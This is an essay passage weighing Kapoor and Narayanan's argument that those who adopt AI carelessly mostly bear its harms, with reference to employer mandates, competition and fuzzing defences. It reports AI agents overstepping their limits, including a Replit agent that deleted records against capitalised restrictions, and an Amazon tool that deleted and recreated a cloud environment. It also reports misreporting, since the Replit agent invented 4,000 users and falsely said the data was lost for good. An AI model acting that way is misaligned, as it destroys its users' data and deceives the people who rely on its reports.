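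Critics reply that many people are not so cautious. The AI Futures Project cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 after what the group describes as an untested update. Grok went offline briefly, and after it returned, millions of people kept using it to check facts. RealClearBooks' *AI's Blank Space* (2026) describes people with no computing background letting an agent called OpenClaw answer their email and manage their files. Some also let it write and apply new code.

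Employers can also push people to delegate. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* reports that in 2025 Amazon required engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. Weeks later, the tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. A target like that encourages engineers to use the tool whether or not they trust it, though the timing doesn't prove that the target caused the outage.

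The same article gives more detail about Jason Lemkin, whose Replit agent deleted his database. He had taken more care than many users would, writing his main restrictions in capital letters. The agent still deleted 1,206 records of executives, added 4,000 invented users and wrongly told him that the data was lost for good.

Still, Amazon and Lemkin suffered much of the harm themselves, so they had a strong reason to change their habits. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument works well in such cases but badly when the harm falls on strangers, as it did on Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that countries have little reason to compete by neglecting AI safety, because accidents from careless adoption mostly happen at home, as they do with nuclear power. That is much less true of software that can break into computers abroad.

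Competition between developers is another pressure. Canal, of the AI-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that AI companies know that they and their rivals have an incentive to build the best model and bring it to market faster. A company that pays for its own accidents may still accept more of them if it would otherwise lose customers.

The journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) starts from Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology. According to their reply, he accepts what they say about jobs but thinks AI's risks are different because new abilities can surprise even the developers. If he is right, the revised claim is harder to apply, since nobody can reliably list the people able to do great harm before a new model's abilities are known.

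Kapoor and Narayanan propose investing in defences that work whoever the attacker is. They note that "fuzzers", programs that find software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of odd inputs, have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to download. Defenders had better access to the software under test, so they gained more from fuzzers than attackers did. That advantage depends on someone being responsible for fixing the flaws, and the makers of off-brand TV boxes have shown little interest in doing so. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and call the US government's record on such investment underwhelming.
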